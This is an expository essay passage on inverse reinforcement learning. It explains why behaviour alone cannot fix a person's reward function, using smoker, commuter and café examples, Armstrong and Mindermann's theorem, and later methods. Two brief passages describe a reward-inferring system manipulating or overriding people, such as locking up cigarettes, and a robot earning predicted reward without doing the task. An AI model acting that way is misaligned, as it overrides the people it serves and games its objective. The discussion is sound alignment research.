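Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 covers every such case. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. This is the indifferent planner from the table, and it also outputs π when the reward is 1 or −1 instead of 0. The theorem's second half puts a weak limit on planners. Any planner that can produce π will produce it for some reward function.

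A system that wants to help the smoker might therefore look for a policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and co-authors to show that it can't protect itself very far. Let rewards lie between −1 and 1, and write $J_R^*$ for the best possible return under $R$. Then for any policy π that the system follows,

$$\max_{R}\left[J_R^* - J_R(\pi)\right] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\left[J_R^* - J_R(\pi')\right]$$

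In words, every policy risks at least half of the largest shortfall that any policy could suffer.

The reason is that if $R$ is a candidate, so is −R. Let $M$ be the largest possible shortfall from the best return, and let π′ be a policy with that shortfall under $R$. Under $R$, the return of the system's policy π lies between the return of π′ and the best return, and π falls short by the gap between its return and the best one. Under −R, the order of returns is reversed, so π falls short by at least the gap between its return and that of π′. The two gaps add up to $M$, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

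Suppose the system decides whether there are cigarettes in the smoker's house. If smoking is worth 1 to him and not smoking is worth −1, he loses 2 points when the system removes the cigarettes. If the rewards are the other way round, he loses 2 points when the system supplies cigarettes. If the system tosses a coin, he loses 1 point on average in either case, which is half the maximum loss, and no other policy has a smaller average loss in its worst case.

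The bound concerns the worst reward function in a set that includes absurd ones, and it doesn't measure how likely that reward function is. Somebody who thinks anti-rational people are rare can expect to do far better than a coin toss, but they can't get that belief from the smoker's behaviour.

### Why more observation may not help

Suppose the observer gives the smoker a nicotine patch, which removes his craving, and he doesn't smoke that evening. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that he never liked cigarettes and only gave in to an urge. A rational planner can also explain his behaviour if a cigarette is worth 1 to him when he has a craving and −1 when he doesn't, much as a painkiller is worth taking only for a headache. An anti-rational planner explains it with the signs reversed, and an indifferent planner simply outputs "smoke without a patch, don't smoke with one".

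With a known planner, a new environment helps because it gives the observer a new equation in the same unknowns. That is how the impatient neighbour revealed what the lake was worth, and how Amin and Singh's experimenter could find the whole reward function except for its units. With an unknown planner, each new environment also brings a new unknown, which is what the planner does there. Armstrong and Mindermann put this in terms of probability:

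$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the observer has to average over planners, weighting each by $P(p)$, its probability before he has seen anything. Without $P(p)$, this average is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their theorem for an observer who already knows the person's complete policy and can predict everything they will do, so he would learn nothing from further observation.

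Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, reaches a similar conclusion from a more practical starting point. It considers a plan in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences and tries to improve the world according to them. The "easy" version of the problem assumes the system has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?* illustrates how generous this assumption is with a system that could place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do.

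According to Christiano, the hard part is finding a policy better than the one the system learns from. With unlimited data, the system could predict every cigarette the smoker will light, but it still couldn't tell which were mistakes. To do that, it would need what the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* calls a "mistake model", which is another name for a planner.

Another problem with simulated lives, according to a commenter in that discussion, is that different experiences may turn someone into a different person with different values. The extra environments might then change the smoker's reward function instead of revealing it. Starting every simulation from his present memories, as one reply suggests, would keep the person the same at the outset, but the system would still need to know which of his simulated choices were mistakes.

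### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann define a *normative assumption* as an assumption about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observed behaviour, but that lets an observer pick out reasonable planner-reward pairs. Examples are that people are not anti-rational, that cravings can make people act against their own interests, and that people who say they regret something usually do. They argue that a general preference for simple explanations can't pick out reasonable pairs.

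People often agree about each other's motives. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. These shared assumptions explain how the smoker's friends can all think he would be happier without cigarettes. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, since they may share a false assumption.

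Looking inside the person's head could provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one other hand can beat. She could fold, but she calls, which ends the game and pays the winner. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

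Suppose an observer could read the procedure in Alice's brain. In the first case, the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. In the second, it estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if that chance is below a half. The observer could tell the cases apart, provided he knows which part of the procedure stands for "cards" and which for "chance of winning". A brain has no such labels, so he has to interpret it, which brings in new assumptions.

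The choice of pair is more urgent when the system can influence the person. Suppose it shows the smoker an advertisement, and he starts smoking two cigarettes an evening. Under one pair he is still rational and now wants two, while under another he wants none and the advertisement has overridden his judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system which maximises an inferred reward has an incentive to override people whenever they are not fully rational, because it could get more reward by making them choose differently. A system that had settled on the urge-driven pair, for example, might lock up his cigarettes.

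### Writing down the possible biases

Evans and colleagues supply the missing information by listing the ways a person might be irrational. Their agents can have false beliefs, and they can discount the future *hyperbolically*, which means that the value of a reward $d$ steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd). Someone who discounts like this may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

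This makes the example of the urge-driven smoker more exact. Suppose a cigarette is worth 4 points while he smokes it and −6 one step later, for a total of −2, and that k = 1. Four steps before the evening, he values it at 4/5 − 6/6 = −0.2 and plans not to smoke. When the evening comes, he values it at 4 − 6/2 = 1 and smokes. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a *sophisticated* agent does and might avoid walking home past the tobacconist.

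Evans and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing where to eat. Their agent walks around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive agent who prefers the café sets off towards it but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. The program calculates which of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error best explain the observed walks. It treats all values within set limits as equally likely beforehand.

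In one test, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking the long way round. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and that the café visit was an error. Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. That range includes an even split, so the result only weakly supports the program's answer.

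Other experiments gave clearer results, but the judges' explanations depended on what they knew. When 120 people knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it choose the café twice before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of a naive walk. People without this information preferred other explanations, such as that the agent didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open.

The result depends heavily on the list of possible agents. Every agent on it either chooses at random or leans towards what it values, so the list excludes the anti-rational smoker. The result also depends on the starting probabilities, and the figure of 0.59 rises if large random errors are given a lower one. Evans and colleagues use human judges as their standard of correctness, so the judges' normative assumptions determine what counts as success. They acknowledge that learning preferences requires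 built-in assumptions, and say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

### Learning the biases from data

No list is likely to contain every human bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to train a neural network to act as the planner.

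They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This wasn't enough to identify the reward, because someone who always maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its negative. They then tried adding two further assumptions, each separately. The first was that the person is close to optimal, which they built in by initially training the network to imitate an optimal planner. The second was that the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks.

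Shah and colleagues used simulated agents as demonstrators, in 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or hyperbolic in how they discounted future rewards. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward this earned, averaged over all the demonstrators.

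| Method | Main source of the missing information | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner first, then the rewards | Known rewards in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn both together from a near-optimal start | Demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | Fixed planner | 79.7% |
| Assume an optimal planner | Fixed planner | 67.0% |
| Learn both together without that start | None beyond a shared planner | 2.6% |

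The method in the last row predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62% for the method with known rewards. It had learned a planner and a reward that worked well together, but the reward was almost useless to any other planner. An observer who chose the method with the best predictions would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at inferring the reward.

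Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network planned imprecisely. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the network with known rewards about 87%. The exact planner did better even for the noiseless demonstrators with systematic biases, although it had the wrong model of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach would need better networks to be practical. They tested it only on simulated agents, and they considered it a strong assumption that one planner applies to all tasks.

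### Learning from examples with known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the imprecise planner by not learning a planner at all. They collect examples of behaviour together with the true rewards behind it, and train a network to go straight from one to the other. For each task, the network sees some demonstrations τ and a state $s$, and learns to predict the reward $R(s)$ by making the average squared error as small as possible:

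$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat{R}_\theta(s, \tau) - R(s)\big)^2\right]$$

The new method came close to the maximum reward for every kind of demonstrator on Shah and colleagues' mazes, and it matched or beat the 2019 method each time. The imprecision that held back the earlier work was therefore an engineering problem. But the new method still needed 7,000 tasks with known rewards, 5,000 for training and 2,000 for checking.

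Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. They measured progress towards the goal, where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching it. In one experiment the robot had to pick up an object and move it to a destination, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the destination. The robot scored 0.82 with the learned reward and 0.90 with the true reward. Three standard methods that learn from demonstrations alone scored 0 or less.

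The method could even learn from a demonstrator who reached for the mirror image of the goal. This demonstrator resembles the anti-rational planner, which cannot be identified from behaviour alone. The network learned from the labelled examples that the goal was always on the opposite side, so it could reverse the error.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the learned reward approaches the average of the true rewards that go with the observed behaviour as the number of training examples grows without limit. Suppose the training set contains 100 evening smokers, 30 of whom value a cigarette at 1 and 70 at −1. The network will predict −0.4 for any new evening smoker. The training set supplies the probabilities that Armstrong and Mindermann's formula was missing. If that set contains too many reluctant smokers, the system will try to make contented ones quit.

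The proof also requires new people to behave like those in the training set, and the labels have to cover the states a system might reach when it acts on the learned reward. Where the labels didn't, the robot sometimes found ways to earn predicted reward without doing the task. When demonstrators circled a wrong location, reducing the data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each lowered the score for picking up and placing objects from 0.78 to 0.02. A variant that predicted the right actions instead of the rewards still scored 0.70 with the same amount of data, but its policy would become outdated if the environment changed.

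In these experiments, a simulator supplied the true rewards and scripts supplied the behaviour. With real people, a researcher could pay volunteers to reach a goal in a game and record the mistakes they make. But Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks, so mistakes in a game may be little help in understanding a man who craves nicotine. The researcher could instead label examples of smoking, but would first have to decide which smokers really wanted their cigarettes.

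## Choosing the simplest reward

Researchers who study real people rarely have examples with known rewards, and many instead assume that the simplest explanation of the behaviour is the right one.

"Simple" can mean different things. The commuter's coffee reward is zero everywhere except at the interchange, while her time reward puts a number on every leg of every journey. A rule that favours rewards with few non-zero entries would choose the coffee reward. But the time reward also has a short description, "lose a point for every ten minutes", which covers even railways she has never used. Researchers who know the planner usually look for small or sparse rewards. If the planner is unknown, the planner and the reward have to be simple together, and the standard measure is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

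### A linear programme for choosing rewards

Ng and Russell assumed an optimal planner, a known environment and a reward that depends only on the state. A reward then fits if, in every state, the observed action leads on average to at least as much value as any other action. Every constant reward passes this test, including the reward that is zero everywhere. To get rid of these, Ng and Russell chose the fitting reward that maximises

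$$\sum_s \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,\pi(s))}\left[V(s')\right] - \max_{a \neq \pi(s)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[V(s')\right] \Big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ if the person keeps following the observed policy. The first sum is the *margin*, the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, added up over all states. Constant rewards have a margin of zero, so this sum favours rewards under which the person's choices matter. The second sum is the total size of the rewards, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalised. Each reward must stay between −R_max and R_max, because otherwise scaling up every reward could improve the score without limit. Since $V$ depends linearly on the rewards, standard linear programming software can solve the problem quickly.

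Suppose that on Saturdays the commuter is always at home, on the bridge or at the lake. She can take a step towards the lake or a step towards home, and at either end she can also stay where she is. She always walks to the lake and stays there. With γ = 0.9, and with $L$, $B$ and $H$ for the rewards of the lake, the bridge and home, the margin works out as

$$3.8\,L - 1.8\,B - 2\,H$$

If R_max is 10, the chosen reward depends on the penalty as follows.

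| Penalty λ | Home | Bridge | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The commuter does the same thing in every row, so the penalty alone determines whether she appears to hate her home. Maximising the margin lowers the reward of every place she leaves, which amounts to assuming that leaving it mattered a great deal to her. She might actually value home at 6, the bridge at 0 and the lake at 10. She would still walk to the lake, but no penalty makes the programme choose this reward. If the path to the lake closed, she would want to stay at home, but a system that had used a penalty of 1.9 would leave her on the bridge.

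The last row shows that too strong a penalty brings back the all-zero reward. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the critical value at which this happens, which is 3.8 on the walk. They suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest non-trivial reward. They also tested the programme on a 16-by-16 grid, with λ = 2 and the complete optimal policy as data. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 would mean exactly proportional), and the best actions under the two rewards matched in 94% of states. The programme's constraints allow only rewards that make the observed policy optimal, so the mismatches are presumably ties between actions. Even so, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin a task.

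In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) describe the margin and the penalty as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. Their own programme requires the observed action to beat every alternative by at least 1 in every state, then picks the reward with the smallest total size. On the Saturday walk this gives 1 for the lake, 0 for the bridge and −0.1 for home, so under this reward the commuter slightly dislikes her home. Komanduru and Honorio prove that, with enough data about the environment, the observed policy is very likely to be optimal for the reward they recover. They don't claim that it is the person's reward, and their strict margin rules out anyone who is indifferent between two courses of action.

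### Rewards that seldom change

The linear programme works poorly when a person pursues several goals in turn. If the commuter walks to the bakery and then back past her house to the park, her steps contradict each other under most fixed rewards, and the programme is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by cutting the record into stretches and finding a separate reward for each, but in their demonstration they supplied the cut points themselves.

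Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose the simplest reward that explains the behaviour. They assume a maximum causal entropy planner, known transition probabilities and a fixed number of steps. They also allow the reward to change at every step, which makes it much more ambiguous. The formula from Cao and colleagues left one free number for each state, but here there is one for each state at each step. A grid with 25 states and 50 steps therefore has 1,250 free numbers.

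Shehab and colleagues look for a reward that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes over time. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each stretch for as long as some constant reward explains the behaviour within it, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes, and that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They don't prove that it finds the true reward. A person's goals might change more often than is needed to explain her behaviour, and when several constant rewards fit the same stretch, the algorithm takes any one of them.

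In one test, the true reward changed five times at random moments. Given the exact policy, or 8 million recorded runs, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times. With 1 million runs it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. The test scored the timing of the changes, not the rewards. An observer with little data would conclude that the agent's reward changed much less often than it did.

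Shehab and colleagues also try another kind of simplicity, where the reward may change at every step but always mixes the same few features. For example, an animal might care about water and its nest, in proportions that vary through the day. If each step's reward is a column in a table, the number of features needed is the table's *rank*, which is the number of independent columns. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise a standard substitute called the nuclear norm, which usually gives a low rank but doesn't guarantee the lowest.

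They then used the learned reward in two new grids, one with added walls and one with squares where the agent tends to get stuck. They measured how well the resulting policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward (higher scores are better). With walls, the low-rank reward scored −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 and −1.355 for two older methods. With sticky squares, it scored −1.244, against −1.222 for the true reward, and again beat both older methods. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because one of the older methods can only learn a reward that never changes, and the true reward changed throughout.

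These are good results for transfer, where the ambiguity does the most harm. But Shehab and colleagues built the true reward from exactly two features, so a method that looks for few features was bound to do well. How well it would work on a person depends on whether her tastes also depend on only a few features.

### The length of an explanation

Preferring sparse rewards doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because an indifferent planner can produce any behaviour with the sparsest possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether preferring simple planner–reward pairs would help. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly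 have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. A simplicity prior based on this measure typically halves a candidate's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

A simplicity prior often makes inference possible when any hypothesis fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here because some of the most absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are also among the shortest.

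The argument begins with a lower limit on the complexity of any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. Running p on R gives the policy π, and the instruction to do that is short, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π alone.

Then they construct three pairs that come close to this limit:

- The *indifferent pair* has the indifferent planner, written $p_\pi$, and the reward that is zero everywhere.
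- The *greedy pair* has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward $R_\pi$ that pays 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The *anti-greedy pair* has a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward $-R_\pi$.

According to the greedy pair, the evening smoker is perfectly rational and does everything for its own sake. He smokes after dinner because doing so has a reward of 1, and if he says he wishes he could stop, he says it because saying so also has a reward of 1. A system that maximised $R_\pi$ would try to keep his life exactly as it is. Under the anti-greedy pair, he is anti-rational at every moment.

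Each pair consists of π plus a few lines of code. Writing $c_1$ for the cost of running a planner on a reward and $c_2$ for the cost of building the indifferent pair from π,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_2 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every pair (p, R) that fits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker's behaviour takes a million bits to describe and that each cost is 100 bits. The indifferent pair then takes at most 1,000,100 bits, and no pair can take fewer than 999,900. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

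### A reward and its opposite

The simplicity prior also struggles to tell a sensible pair from its mirror image. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with a reward what $p$ would do with its negative. The two reversals cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Two short instructions, negating p and negating R, turn (p, R) into (−p, −R) and back again. The shortest description of one pair therefore can't be much longer than the shortest description of the other.

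Suppose the urge-driven pair is the right account of the smoker, and he likes his dinner and his daughter's visits. In the mirror image, he likes cigarettes and hates dinner and his daughter's visits. He still does what he craves, but otherwise chooses the option he likes least, so he has the dinners and the visits anyway. Both pairs predict everything he does, and the mirror image takes at most a few more bits to describe.

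A few bits can still matter. If negating a pair adds ten bits to its description, a prior that halves the weight for every bit favours the original by about a thousand to one. But the correct pair isn't guaranteed to be the shorter one. In a language that described people by what they avoid rather than what they seek, the negated pair might be shorter. Further observation can't correct a wrong starting ratio, since the two pairs always predict the same behaviour.

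### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove

These arguments depend on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stood for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if turning a fitting pair into one of the three above, or into its mirror image, never adds more than $c$ bits. The operations needed for this are short in most ordinary programming languages. For instance, finding the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison. But there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, and how small $c$ must be is a matter of judgement.

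| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs fit the behaviour | Proved |
| Each is within $c$ bits of the shortest pair that fits | Proved, if the language is c-reasonable |
| (−p, −R) is within $c$ bits of (p, R) | Proved, if the language is c-reasonable |
| A pair that matches human judgement is much longer than the shortest | Conjectured |

Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove the conjecture because they have no formal definition of a pair that matches human judgement. They point out that having such a definition would nearly solve the problem.

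Armstrong and Mindermann's case for the conjecture starts with the amount of detail in human bias. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A full planner has to specify how large this effect is, for which people, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail makes the planner long, but π is also long because it already contains every price the person would pay in every situation. The conjecture depends on information that π doesn't contain, such as which of those prices reflects what the chocolate is really worth to the person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people judge such questions differently, so a planner-reward pair must also contain information about whoever made the judgement.

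Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has found a short rule for getting from behaviour to values, although people have argued about rationality for thousands of years. They acknowledge that a long search without success is only indirect evidence. Economists do have one short rule, that people choose what they prefer, but taken literally it implies that anyone who misses a goal within their reach wanted to miss it.

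If somebody found a short rule, the conjecture would be false, and the sensible pair would be about as short as the indifferent one instead of thousands of bits longer. But the few bits still separating them would depend on the language, so the sensible pair would be the shorter one only in some languages.

### Other measures of simplicity

A language with enough built-in psychological terms, such as craving, habit and regret, could make the sensible pair the shortest. An object's complexity in one language can differ from its complexity in another by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but there is no limit on how long that program can be. Whoever designed the language would have to decide in advance which explanations of people should have short descriptions, and that decision is a normative assumption.

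Another reply is to count computing time as well as length. This seems to penalise the greedy pair, because the greedy planner has to check every action to find the one that $R_\pi$ rewards, and each check means running π again. Leonid Levin's standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. If the smoker has 1,000 possible actions, running π 1,000 times instead of once adds only about 10 bits. A stricter measure, which adds the running time itself, would penalise the pair far more.

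Neither measure affects the indifferent pair, which runs π only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way around both measures for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. If a planner receives the reward's source code, it can check whether that code is merely a wrapper around π and, if so, run π directly. This works only if planners may read a reward's code as well as its values, so the result for these two pairs is weaker than the result for the indifferent one.

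Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then describe the smoker as indifferent on some days and greedy on the others, choosing the days so that the complexity is evenly divided. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler than such a patchwork. They say most proposals of this kind they have heard were attempts to get around the result and did not come from any principle about planners and rewards.

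### Adding facts about brains and other people

More data wouldn't solve the problem by itself, even if the observer had a complete scan of the smoker's brain. Suppose the observer accepts only explanations that reproduce the scan. The indifferent planner can then be a simulation of that brain which ignores whatever reward it receives. This planner reproduces the scan perfectly and is still about as short as an explanation of the scan can be. The scan helps only if the observer also has a rule for recognising a reward in a brain, such as "the reward is whatever this region computes", and the scan doesn't supply that rule, as with Alice at the poker table.

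Evolution might suggest such a rule. Some researchers explain apparent biases as the best use of a brain with limited computing power in the environments where humans evolved. This explanation could give the observer initial assumptions about planners that don't depend on program length. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to do. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which would imply that a man who uses contraception is making a mistake.

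If one can assume that everybody shares a planner, data about other people helps by ruling out the indifferent planner, which outputs only the smoker's policy and so can't explain neighbours who behave differently. The greedy planner would still fit the data, because the same simple planner can explain everyone if each person gets a different $R_\pi$. The anti-greedy planner would fit for the same reason. Even data on a million neighbours could therefore show that the smoker is unusual without showing which of his actions are mistakes.

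### A claim about people or a convenience

Ng and Russell presented their selection method as a set of natural heuristics for removing ambiguity, so choosing the simplest reward is a convenience. The Gradient compares their penalty to regularisation in supervised learning. There, a program learns from examples with known answers, and a penalty on complexity keeps it from fitting noise. A researcher can try several penalties and keep the one that predicts new examples best. This test can't choose among the non-zero rewards in the table for the Saturday walk, because they all predict the same walk. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes regularisation in IRL as a way to select one explanation among many, and adds that the inferred intent may not be ethically acceptable.

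Shehab and colleagues say that rewards with few changes are easier to interpret and better reflect the structure of real tasks. Being easier to interpret is a good reason to show someone a simple reward, but it isn't evidence that the reward is correct. The claim about real tasks could be false. For example, a commuter may care a little about the coffee, the view, the crowding and a busker, and a sparse reward would leave out most of these.

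When the planner is known, new environments can test such a claim. If the path to the lake closes and the commuter goes home, the reward that put home at −10 and the bridge at 0 was wrong. But when the planner is unknown, the trip home could be a mistake, so this test fails too. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, could resolve the remaining ambiguity. They regard the network that Shah and colleagues started from near-optimal behaviour as a promising first attempt. Even the modest assumption that people seldom hate their own homes would rule out two of the four rewards in the table, regardless of their length.

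## Averaging over the candidates or guarding against the worst

Even the modest assumption that people rarely hate their own homes is an opinion about people. Other rules supposedly need no such opinion. They keep every reward function that fits the behaviour and search for a policy that does acceptably across all of them.

We can test these rules on the café at the interchange. When the surprise dish was equally likely to be fish or mushrooms, the commuter's orders showed that it was worth 0 to her on average, compared with 1 for the sandwich. So if fish is worth x points to her, mushrooms are worth −x, and her old orders fit every value of x. Now that the chance of fish is 90%, the dish is worth 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x. A system that orders lunch for her should pick the surprise dish if x is above 1.25 and the sandwich otherwise.

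### Three ways to use the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups according to how they treat the shortfall. Let $J'_R(\pi')$ be the expected return of policy π′ in the deployment environment under reward $R$. The shortfall of π′ is then

$$\Delta_R(\pi') = \max_{\pi''} J'_R(\pi'') - J'_R(\pi')$$

*Best-case* methods take any reward from the feasible set $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ and find the best policy for it:

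$$\min_{\pi'}\; \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_\pi} \Delta_R(\pi')$$

*Worst-case* methods choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. They consider only the candidates inside some bounded set $\mathcal{B}$, such as all rewards between −1 and 1:

$$\min_{\pi'}\; \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}_\pi \cap \mathcal{B}} \Delta_R(\pi')$$

*Average-case* methods give each candidate a weight $w(R)$ and choose the policy with the smallest weighted average shortfall:

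$$\min_{\pi'} \int_{\mathcal{R}_\pi} w(R)\, \Delta_R(\pi')\, dR$$

Suppose that x lies between −10 and 10, with every value equally likely. The three rules then give three different lunches.

| Rule | What the system orders | Average shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-case | Surprise dish if the algorithm happens to find an x above 1.25, otherwise the sandwich | 2.5 or 1.5 | 9 or 7 |
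| Worst-case | Surprise dish on 44% of days | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Average-case | Sandwich every day | 1.5 | 7 |

The best-case formula hardly narrows the choice of policy, because any policy that is best for some feasible reward has a shortfall of zero under that reward. All such policies tie, and the details of the algorithm determine which one it selects. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, report that most popular algorithms work this way and give no estimate of how large the true shortfall might be.

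The worst-case system mixes its orders to hedge. Always ordering the sandwich loses 7 points a day if x is 10, and always ordering the surprise dish loses 9 if x is −10. If the system orders the surprise dish on 7 days out of 16, it loses an average of 3.9 points a day in either case.

The average-case rule minimises the average shortfall, which Lazzati and Metelli prove is equivalent to planning with a single reward function, the weighted average of all the candidates. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the average of its returns across the candidates equals its return under the average reward. At the café the average x is 0, so the system treats the commuter as indifferent to fish and mushrooms, although there was no reason to think she is. If the weights covered only the range from −2 to 10, the average x would be 4, the dish would be worth 3.2, and the system would order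 it every day.

### Bayesian and maximum entropy methods

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats the weights as probabilities. The researcher starts with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour. The demonstrations then raise the probability of rewards that make them likely and lower the others, usually on the assumption that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The result is a *posterior*. For two rewards and data $D$,

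$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

If the two rewards are behaviourally equivalent under the assumed planner in the observed environment, the first fraction on the right is always 1, so their relative probability stays where the prior set it. If the researcher initially thinks the time reward is three times as probable as the coffee reward, it will still be three times as probable after ten years of watching the commuter on the same railway. Data would change this ratio only if the two rewards predicted different behaviour.

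A posterior is still more useful than a single guess because it shows where the data leaves the reward uncertain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using it to find policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty and to gather more data where the uncertainty matters. But a posterior is hard to compute, and the paper notes that some earlier work gave up important parts of the uncertainty to make the calculation manageable. It presents its own method as a step towards larger problems.

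Maximum entropy IRL can look like a way to avoid a prior, but it settles only the behaviour and not the reward. Suppose another railway offers a direct train that takes 40 minutes and a route with one change that takes 30, and a traveller takes the change on 73% of mornings. Let $m$ be the value to her of saving ten minutes and $c$ the value of making a change. With α = 1, the weights reproduce her behaviour exactly when

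$$m + c = 1$$

She may care only about time (m = 1, c = 0), like changing trains and not care about time (m = 0, c = 1), or dislike changing but dislike long journeys more (m = 3, c = −2). If the direct train's journey time falls to 30 minutes, she will change trains on 50%, 73% or 12% of mornings, respectively.

An algorithm that reports one of these answers must have picked it on other grounds. If it starts with both weights at zero and takes small steps to reduce the mismatch, it ends at m = 0.5 and c = 0.5. If the researcher had recorded the journeys in minutes instead of tens of minutes, the same algorithm would end at m = 0.99 and c = 0.01, so its conclusion about whether the traveller likes changing trains would depend on the unit of time.

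### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Ramachandran and Amir suggested giving equal weight to all reward functions within fixed limits. Equal weights seem the obvious way to express no opinion, but they need limits because the feasible set is unbounded and equal weight cannot be spread over all of it.

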